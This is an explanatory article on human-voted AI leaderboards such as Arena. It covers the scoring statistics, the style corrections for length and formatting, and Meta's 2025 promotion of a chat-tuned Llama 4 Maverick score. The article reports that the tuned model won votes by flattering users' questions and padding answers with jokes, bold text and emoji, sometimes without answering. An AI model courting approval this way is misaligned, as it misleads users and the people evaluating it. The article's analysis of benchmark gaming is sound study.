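# Human-preference leaderboards and how AI developers game them

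## How human-voted rankings of AI models work

A human-preference leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare their answers. The best known began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two chatbots without knowing which they are, and picks the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into a score for each AI model, and the leaderboard lists the models in order of score. Developers cite their rankings, the press reports them and buyers consult them, so a higher rank has commercial value whether or not the product is better.

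### Why fixed tests were not enough

Most tests of language models (the systems behind chatbots) consist of a fixed list of questions with known answers. They cost little and anyone can rerun them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), in which the founders of the platform of that name described their method, argued that such tests increasingly failed to reflect how people use chatbots. Closed questions don't capture the back-and-forth of real use. They also leak into training data over time, so a good score may only show that the model has seen the answers. And many requests have no single correct answer. For example, ten different rewrites of an awkward email can all be fine.

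Their remedy, Arena, takes fresh questions from its users and replaces the answer key with the users' preferences. These are separate choices, since a weekly programming contest has fresh questions with right answers. Giving up the answer key let Arena cover poetry and travel plans as well as code, but it also means that only the voter checks whether an answer is true.

The fresh prompts were varied. Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic and found about 600 clusters, the largest holding only 1% of the total.

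### From prompt to vote

Arena calls one comparison a battle. The visitor types any prompt, and the platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four buttons on the screen: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote.

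Anonymity matters because voters who knew the models' names could vote for a brand. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous and excludes those from a separate mode where visitors choose two models by name. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker.

Voters choose the better of two answers instead of giving marks out of ten, because people grade differently and there is no way to hold tens of thousands of voters to one standard. However, these votes don't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. A vote for A shows that someone liked A more than B, but A may still have been poor.

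Battles in the early data (up to January 2024) were mostly short, averaging 1.3 turns, with prompts of about 95 tokens (word fragments) and answers of about 270. English made up 77% of conversations.

To check the quality of these votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students act as experts and judge 160 randomly chosen battles again. The students judged blind and used a search engine to check facts. Each battle pitted GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, against one of two weaker models. The crowd agreed with an expert 73 to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

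Much of that agreement is to be expected, because GPT-4-Turbo won 76 to 89% of these battles, depending on who judged. Two people who favoured it that often but otherwise voted independently would still agree in roughly 67 to 75% of cases (the exact figure depends on how ties are counted). The check therefore supports the claim that voters can usually spot a much stronger model, but it provides little evidence that they can separate two models of nearly equal quality, as they must at the top of a ranking.

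The founders also tried to catch junk voters by comparing each person's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. In a small test with 25 abnormal and 25 normal users, the stricter setting correctly flagged 13 abnormal users, missed the other 12, and wrongly flagged one normal user.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On Arena's scale, where R stands for a model's Arena score, the chance that A beats B is

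$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. With a gap of 4 points, the stronger model wins 50.6% of the time. With a gap of 17 points it wins 52.4%, and with 100 points it wins 64%. The 10 and the 400 in the formula are conventions from chess. Chiang and colleagues write the same formula with base e, so one unit on their scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Arena points.

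A computer estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, which means finding the set of scores that would have made the votes cast most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. At first, Arena used Elo, the chess system that updates a player's rating after every game. Elo suits players who improve or decline, but a released version of a model mostly stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit all the battles together. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley-Terry because it gave better statistical estimates.

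A score based on a limited number of votes is uncertain. If a model has fought n battles against equally strong opponents, and ties are ignored, its win rate has a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.5/√n, which is 0.9 percentage points for 3,000 votes. Near an even match, one Arena point changes the expected win rate by about 0.14 percentage points, so the score has a standard error of about 6 Arena points. In general, the score's standard error is 347/√n points, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

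Arena publishes this uncertainty as a confidence interval, the ± figure beside a score. LMArena gives an example with 95% intervals in its announcement of the open-source code behind the rankings. If the votes were collected again many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true score. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so 3,000 votes give roughly ±12 points. If two models were 4 points apart, they would need roughly 29,000 battles against each other to narrow the interval around that gap to ±4 points.

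### What the calculation takes for granted

One assumption is that the votes in the calculation are an unbiased sample of the votes a model would get. Arena favours pairs of models whose results are still uncertain, because votes on those pairs are more informative. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this method to estimate the win rates between pairs equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. To correct for the uneven sampling, the calculation gives more weight to votes on pairs that Arena was less likely to show.

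These weights work because the platform knows how likely it was to draw each pair. They can't correct for votes left out of the calculation, or for a score published only because it was high. The ± figure applies to a model that was measured once and whose score would have been published whether it was high or low.

Chiang and colleagues expected voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models, and warned that prompts typed into a chat site may not resemble use in specialised work. More votes from the same groups narrow the confidence intervals but don't make the sample more representative.

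Bradley-Terry also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Under the formula, if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A must beat C 76% of the time. But real models are better at some topics than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. A single score for each model averages over these differences, and the average depends on which topics users ask about. The founders point out that their intervals remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. In that case, the intervals surround the best-fitting single score, which may still predict the result of a particular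 pairing badly.

The last requirement is that a chain of battles must link every two models, through shared opponents if the two never met. If A and B had fought only each other, and C and D likewise, adding 500 points to both A and B would not change how well the scores fit the votes, so the ranking of A against C would be arbitrary. The platform has hundreds of models and retires some every month, so the links between old and new ones depend on which models stay in circulation. Models outside the public list can also serve as links. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) explained that battles against unlisted models carry information about the listed ones and so reduce the error in their scores.

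### From student project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started collecting votes for Chatbot Arena in April 2023 under LMSYS, a research collaboration among several universities. (*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives the launch date as May 2023.) By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. The project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

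In spring 2025 the researchers formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which operated as LMArena. *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* (McKay) put its audience at a million visitors a month, and Arena (2026) counted more than 3 million total votes by then. When the company shortened its name in January 2026, Arena claimed more than 5 million monthly users. In June its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported over 10 million monthly visitors, more than 82 million total votes, and fast-growing revenue from evaluations sold to AI developers and other companies (*$100M in eight months*). UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* relays a later claim of tens of millions of visitors a month. All of these recent figures come from the company.

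Each ranking is based on far fewer votes than Arena collects in total. The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November used 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Most of the difference is presumably because Arena runs separate rankings for images, video, web design and other uses, and discards votes cast when the models' names were visible.

### The top of the ranking in November 2026

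Arena's page lists scores without confidence intervals, but ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, includes them for 23 to 29 November. The words in brackets are settings for how much computation a model uses to answer.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 |
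| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 |
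| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 |

The intervals follow the square-root rule quite closely. It predicts ±10 for Carbon, ±4 for Argon and a little over ±2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The published figures for the last two are slightly wider, as expected, because the opponents' scores are also uncertain and lopsided battles provide less information.

Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, well within the margin of error. Two weeks earlier, ITHome (2026) reported the same two models 4 points apart, at 1526 ±10 and 1522 ±5, and called them tied for first place. Carbon's vote count barely changed between the two lists, from 4,273 to 4,255, so a surge of new votes for Carbon doesn't explain the wider gap.

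Beside each model's rank, Arena prints a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places the model could hold if the true scores fell anywhere within their intervals. On the rounded figures above, Carbon's spread runs from 1 to 4, and each of the next three models could also be first. Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Under this generous rule, Claude Opus 5.5 ties with Carbon because it could be as high as third, even though their score intervals don't overlap.

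A direct test of a single pair would need a smaller gap to separate two models. If the errors are independent, the 15-point gap between Carbon and Neon just exceeds the 95% margin for their difference, about 13 points. But running that test on every pair in a list of 427 models will produce many "significant" gaps by luck alone, so Chiang and colleagues recommended wider intervals for ranking.

### Why rank matters to developers

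The top ten models span 26 points. By the formula, the first would beat the tenth in about 54% of battles. A reader choosing a chatbot could reasonably ignore that difference, but a developer may not be able to, because the public mostly sees the rank. The tenth model would draw level with the third if it gained 11 points, which amounts to 16 more wins per thousand battles against an evenly matched opponent.

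AI developers, newsletters and bloggers all cite these rankings. Chiang and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading developers cited Arena widely, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, says every major AI developer uses it. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI reported it under the headline *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. Smaller rankings are cited too. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, introduced a new coding model from the French company Mistral by mentioning its joint first place on Copilot Arena, a sister ranking for programming help.

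Buyers get the rankings secondhand, through guides such as the one that TechCentral (2026), a South African technology site, publishes for readers choosing an AI tool. TechCentral took its choice of everyday assistant directly from Arena's text ranking. It warns that people may like an answer that is wrong and that leading models a few points apart are statistically tied, but its summary table still names one front-runner and one runner-up.

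These are the conditions for Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original observation in the 1970s about monetary policy, where statistical patterns broke down once governments tried to use them to set policy. Arena uses people's preferences between two answers as a measure of how useful a model is. As long as developers aim only at useful models, votes and usefulness should rise together. But a developer who aims at votes will make any change that wins them, even if it does nothing for users or leaves them worse off. Real improvements win votes too, so a higher score alone doesn't show which kind of change produced it.

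## Long and heavily formatted answers

One of the easiest ways for developers to win votes is to change how a model's answers look. People comparing two answers tend to choose the longer one, and the one with more headings, bold text and bullet points. Language models produce this formatting in Markdown, plain-text symbols that chat sites display as headings and lists. Adding one sentence to a model's instructions can make its answers longer without improving its knowledge or skill.

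Researchers knew about the preference for long answers before Arena corrected for it. In 2023 a group at Stanford built AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which one AI model judges the answers of others. The developers didn't correct the AI judge's preference for long answers, because the human judges in their data had similar biases. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that AI systems could exploit the AI judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

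In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model. Many users found Claude better than its rank suggested. In August 2024, this mismatch led LMSYS to publish *Does style matter?*, which introduced a second ranking with length and formatting held equal. LMSYS called the adjustment style control.

### How style control works

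Style control adds four measurements of each answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation: its length in tokens, and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For each measurement x, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers in a battle and divides it by their sum:

$$d = \frac{x_A - x_B}{x_A + x_B}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and equals 0 if the two answers match. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens gives d = 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but d = 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

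The next step rescales the four differences so that their effects are comparable. LMSYS's formula labels this step only "normalize". The usual method is to divide each difference by its standard deviation, which is roughly its typical size across all battles. The conversions into Arena points below assume this method.

The rescaled differences then enter a regression:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \text{ wins}) = (b_A - b_B) + g \cdot z$$

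Here b<sub>A</sub> and b<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two models, z is the four rescaled differences, and g contains a weight for each. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Without the last term, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Fitting the model, again by maximum likelihood, estimates the strengths and weights together. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates how often A would beat B if their answers had the same length and formatting.

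The weights come mostly from variation within pairs of models. Suppose models A and B meet many times, and A's answer is sometimes much longer than B's and sometimes only a little longer. If A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, length gets a positive weight. If A's answers were always longer by the same ratio, the votes between A and B alone couldn't separate the effect of A's length from that of its quality, and the weight would have to come from other pairs.

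LMSYS fitted the regression three times, with these results:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features included, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Arena points, enough to win 56% of battles between equally strong models. A one-standard-deviation difference in lists is worth about 5 points. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting a secondary one. However, the weight on lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is included, presumably because long answers also tend to contain more lists. The combined effect of length and formatting on votes is therefore more certain than the contribution of each feature.

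Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles (ignoring ties), which is a lead of 70 Arena points. A always writes 600 tokens and B always writes 400, so d is 0.2. Assume that this difference equals one standard deviation, and use the length-only weight of 0.267 from the wider data. Length then accounts for 46 of the 70 points, leaving an adjusted lead of 24. If both models wrote answers of equal length, A would win about 53.5% of battles.

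### Which models rose and fell

The table shows how some of the better-known models moved in LMSYS's overall ranking. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Developer | Raw rank | Length held equal | Formatting held equal | Both held equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
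| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | xAI | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | Google | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed first, and the two models that fell furthest were small ones that had ranked level with much larger models. The results gave some support to users who thought Claude was underrated, especially on a subset of difficult prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a shared first place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh. LMSYS also said Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change with both adjustments, and it gained one place on difficult prompts.

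Claude 3 Opus gained two places from the length adjustment and eight from the formatting adjustment, even though length has the larger weight. A model's adjustment depends on both the weight and how far its style differs from its opponents', and Opus probably used much less formatting than they did.

These shifts are good evidence that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini owed part of their rank to style, but they don't show whether OpenAI or xAI chose that style to win votes. Developers commonly train models on human preferences between answers, and if people prefer long, formatted answers, this training will produce them even if nobody is trying to raise the model's leaderboard rank.

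### The same correction with an AI judge

LMSYS cited as a precedent the corrected version of AlpacaEval, released four months earlier. AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

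Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of each instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Their method estimates a separate length weight for each model, whereas Arena's style control uses the same weights for all of them.

An automatic test also makes experiments easier to run. Dubois and colleagues told the same models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could while still giving all the necessary information. The table gives win rates in per cent.

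| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | corrected | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

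A single sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 percentage points, and the correction reduced this to 10. The correction almost eliminated the effect for Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. Claude 2.1's range narrowed only from 15 points to 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo's widened from 5 to 6, although it shrank as a proportion of the model's win rate, which was higher after the correction.

Some of the effect of length that remains after the correction may reflect real differences in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score fell 8 points when it was concise and rose less than 2 when it was detailed, roughly as expected if the short answers were missing content and the long ones mostly added padding. The experiment can't confirm this, because nobody checked what the answers contained.

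The correction also changed the rankings. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while a Mistral-based model from the company Snorkel, with answers more than twice as long, fell eight. Open models trained on preferences lost the most, and Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with such models having exploited the length bias.

As a check, they compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Arena's for 38 models. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). I don't think this proves that the correction isolates quality, because Arena had no style control at the time and its own ranking favored longer answers.

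 The better match shows that the AI judge had favoured length even more than Arena's voters did.

The correction also created a loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting system had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected win rate of 25.9%. Nearly all its short answers had lost, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted far better results at equal length. A penalty on large length weights reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The trick should work less well against Arena's shared weights, because each model contributes only a small part of the votes used to estimate them. However, sharing weights assumes that voters respond to length in the same way whichever model wrote the answer.

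### Padding or content

The main difficulty with style control is that longer answers may also contain more useful information. Suppose two models explain how to appeal against a parking fine, and only the longer answer mentions the deadline. A voter may prefer it for that reason alone, but the regression still attributes part of the win to length. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

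The weights therefore describe associations between style and votes, and a developer can't use them to work out how many votes an extra 100 words of padding would win. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which could measure that effect by showing some voters a plain version of an answer and others a padded version with the same content. The analysis was still observational when Arena extended the adjustment to emoji and positive tone in April 2025.

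That extension also shows a second weakness of the adjustment, which covers only the features on its list. If a developer makes a model more cheerful and voters like it, the original four features won't capture the change, and the extra votes will count toward the model's estimated strength.

LMSYS explained the effect by saying that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and it published the adjusted ranking alongside the raw one. Publishing both is reasonable, because good organisation makes a model's answers more useful. Headings, for example, help a reader find things in a long answer. The raw ranking may suit someone choosing a chatbot to use as it comes, since they get its style along with its knowledge.

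The argument for adjusting scores for style is that style is easy to change. As the AlpacaEval experiment shows, a user who wants more detail can ask for it, but instructions can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Adjusting also reduces the reward for padding, though it removes some of the reward for writing clearly.

### From option to default

Style control began as an optional view. When LMArena relaunched in May 2025, it still described style control as a feature that showed how preferences differ once style is filtered out. By 26 August it had evidently become the default for ordinary chat, because LMArena announced that day that its ranking of models with web search would be an exception and default to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. The changelog begins in mid-July and records no general switch, so the change probably came before mid-July. The November 2026 scores quoted earlier are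 presumably adjusted for style.

The exception exists because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. This is direct evidence that the weights are not fixed properties of voters.

The company has since used the same regression to correct for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same developer as the original chat model had an advantage. The LMArena changelog for May 2026 describes two extra terms that adjust for these effects. Outsiders can examine the method because LMArena's published ranking code includes the style-control extension.

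### What newer votes show

Voters also favor longer answers on SEAL Showdown, a rival to Arena run by Scale AI. These voters are registered users of the company's own chat application. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI adjusted for length alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

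Formatting mattered there too, partly because two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used. o3 rose from ninth to fifth when the calculation controlled for formatting, but fell back to ninth when it also controlled for length and loading time.

Voters also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but said an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. The pattern therefore isn't a good reason for a developer to slow its model down, and the same caution applies to the weights for length and headings.

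All these adjustments use features that someone chose in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead found the features in the data. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds recurring differences between paired answers, and had a language model describe each difference in words. Then they estimated how much each feature changed the win rate, holding word count constant. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might decide the vote.

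Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting raised the win rate in the Arena data by 19 percentage points. The effect is much smaller under LMSYS's 2024 weights. With length held equal, increasing lists, headers and bold together by one standard deviation would raise the win rate in an even match from 50% to only about 52%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Movva and colleagues compared answers with Markdown formatting to answers without it, using newer votes and a narrower set of questions. Still, it seems unsafe to dismiss formatting as a minor effect based on the 2024 figures.

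Preferences also vary with the setting and the voter. Arena's voters liked an informal tone and flippant jokes. Participants in PRISM, a research project that invited people to discuss contentious subjects, disliked informality more than any other general feature that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points. An estimated 18% of annotators still preferred paragraphs, so a single weight for lists gets the direction of their preference wrong.

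Movva and colleagues warn that their features, too, correlate with votes but may not cause them. They point out, however, that a model can learn a feature from preference data whether or not it causes the votes. If good answers happen to contain more bullet points, a developer who trains on the votes may get more bullet points along with, or instead of, better answers.

The largest effect Movva and colleagues reported for Arena came from refusals, which style control does not adjust for. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. In the strongest cases, the refusal was appropriate and the winning answer was often unsafe. When they reversed votes of this kind and recalculated the scores, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, almost twice the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026.

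## Meta's special version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta advertised the Arena score of one version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but released a different version to the public. This was a clearer case of a developer choosing a vote-winning style on purpose. The style-adjusted rankings couldn't show whether OpenAI or xAI had done so.

### The launch claim

Meta announced Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April with two models that anyone could download, the smaller Scout and the larger Maverick. Maverick has 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, so it needs little computation for its size. In the highlights at the top of *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta claimed that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version" scoring 1417 on Arena. Two items later, Meta invited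 readers to download Maverick that day.

According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, the score put Maverick second on Arena, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was remarkable for a model that anyone could download, since the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were closed.

The model with that score appeared on Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", where 03-26 is presumably the date 26 March. The downloadable model was called Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. The news site TechCrunch was the first to report that Meta's fine print described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". So Meta disclosed that the two versions differed, but readers had to notice the word "experimental" and then work out that the score wasn't for the downloadable model.

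### Users notice a difference

People could easily compare the two versions because several companies were already hosting the released one. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* pointed readers to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such hosts. Many users reported that Maverick behaved very differently there than on Arena, even with the standing instructions that Meta recommended.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explained on Monday 7 April that the model on Arena was "just a different model". Its style had won many votes, but in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) he called its character juvenile. He found the released version "quite smart" and reasonable in tone. He thought the Arena version was hurting the reputation of the whole release, partly because it was the easiest one to find and talk to.

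Willison had missed the small print too. He told The Verge that second place had really impressed him, but that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that got it.

The released models had mixed results on other tests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On its index of seven standard tests, Maverick scored 49, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, Maverick did badly when the site Fiction.live tested it with questions about long stories. Given 120,000 tokens of text, it answered 28.1% correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

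### Arena publishes the battles

Arena responded that night with a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced. It said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles for public review, and promised to add the version of Maverick available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share downloadable models. Willison logged the statement at 1:26 am on 8 April, but American reports date it to 7 April because it was still that day in the United States.

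Arena blamed Meta, saying the company had interpreted Arena's policy in a way it didn't expect from model providers. Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that it was updating its policies to prevent such confusion in future.

The complaint was about disclosure, since Arena had no rule against submitting a customised model. The Verge and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* both made this point. heise online also noted that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental", but thought Meta should have said that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. I think this describes the problem fairly, although the headline's accusation of cheating goes further than the rules of the time support.

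The published battles include the users' prompts, both answers and the votes. A sample of 2,000 battles would estimate a model's score only to within about 15 points either way, so it can't confirm the exact rank, but it is enough to show how the model wrote. The Decoder found that the experimental version consistently gave longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and frequent emoji.

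A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter described the answers in more detail. Nearly every one opened by praising the user's question. Replies to simple questions often ran to 1,000 words or more, padded with jokes, bold text and needless numbered lists, and the answer itself might come only after 500 words. The reader guessed that the padding also helped the model because voters are less likely to spot a mistake in a long reply. This is one annoyed person's impression, and nobody counted how often each habit occurred, but it agrees with The Decoder's account on length, formatting and emoji.

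Surge AI, which sells a competing kind of evaluation, gives the example of someone asking the tuned Maverick what time it was. A chatbot without access to a clock can say in one sentence that it doesn't know. Maverick instead produced a series of bulleted options with bold text and emoji, and never answered the question.

The long answers also weaken Meta's claim about cost. Hosting companies charge by the token, so an answer twice as long costs twice as much. The Decoder gives a median price of $0.77 per million output tokens for the released Maverick. At that price, the version with the high score would probably have cost more per answer than the version Meta offered for download.

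### From second place to 32nd

Arena tested the released version within days. By 11 April users had spotted it in 32nd place, and The Decoder confirmed the rank on 12 April. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been available for some time.

A drop of 30 places can't be converted directly into a win rate, because Arena's formula uses the gap in scores, and many models may be within a few points of each other. If the released version scored 150 points below the tuned one, for example, voters would prefer the tuned version's answer in about 70% of battles between them.

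The low rank also doesn't prove that the released model was poor. It was about level with GPT-4o on Artificial Analysis's tests but ranked below it on Arena. The Decoder noted that the same ranking oddly placed Qwen 2.5, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Length and formatting explain some of the tuned version's success. When The Decoder turned on style control, which adjusts for both, that version fell from second place to fifth, and its score fell from 1417 to 1307. The change in rank is the safer guide to the effect of style, because style control re-estimates every model's score, so the 110-point difference is not the size of that effect.

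Fifth is still far above 32nd, probably in part because style control didn't yet adjust for the tuned model's emoji and very cheerful tone. Arena added adjustments for both later that month, using a Google model to grade each chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The tuned Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then dropped in rank, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though this may be partly because stronger models are also more cheerful.

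The tuning may also have made some answers better in ways that people reasonably valued. The gap between fifth and 32nd may exaggerate the difference between the two versions, because a model that writes plainly could rank higher once style is held equal. Battles between the two versions on the same prompts, adjusted for tone as well as length, would help separate these possibilities.

### Meta's account

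Meta didn't deny that it had used a special version. Its spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". By this account, the high score was a by-product of improving the model's chat. Gabriel added that Meta had now released its open version.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a model was tuned for chat or for Arena, because the same changes can serve both aims. Meta's choice of which score to advertise is easier to judge, since it had a general-purpose version ready for release but used the special version's score in its launch announcement.

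A more serious rumour was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions later used to evaluate it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". Users had also reported uneven quality, which he attributed to hosting services needing several days to get their versions of the new models working properly.

Hosting faults could explain some bad answers from the released models, and perhaps part of a low early score. But they don't explain why Meta's Arena entry had a different name and personality, which Meta attributed to customisation. Meta's denial that it trained on test sets doesn't rule out tuning for the Arena either, since a developer can tune a model to please voters without seeing any test questions in advance.

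In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

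LeCun wasn't a neutral witness. He was leaving to found his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes his interview as highly critical of Meta's AI work. But his main claim matches what Meta had already admitted about Arena. He also says Meta switched models to get better results, and suggests it did so for more than one benchmark. His account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because choosing a different model for each test is not the same as training on the test.

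### A real score for an unavailable model

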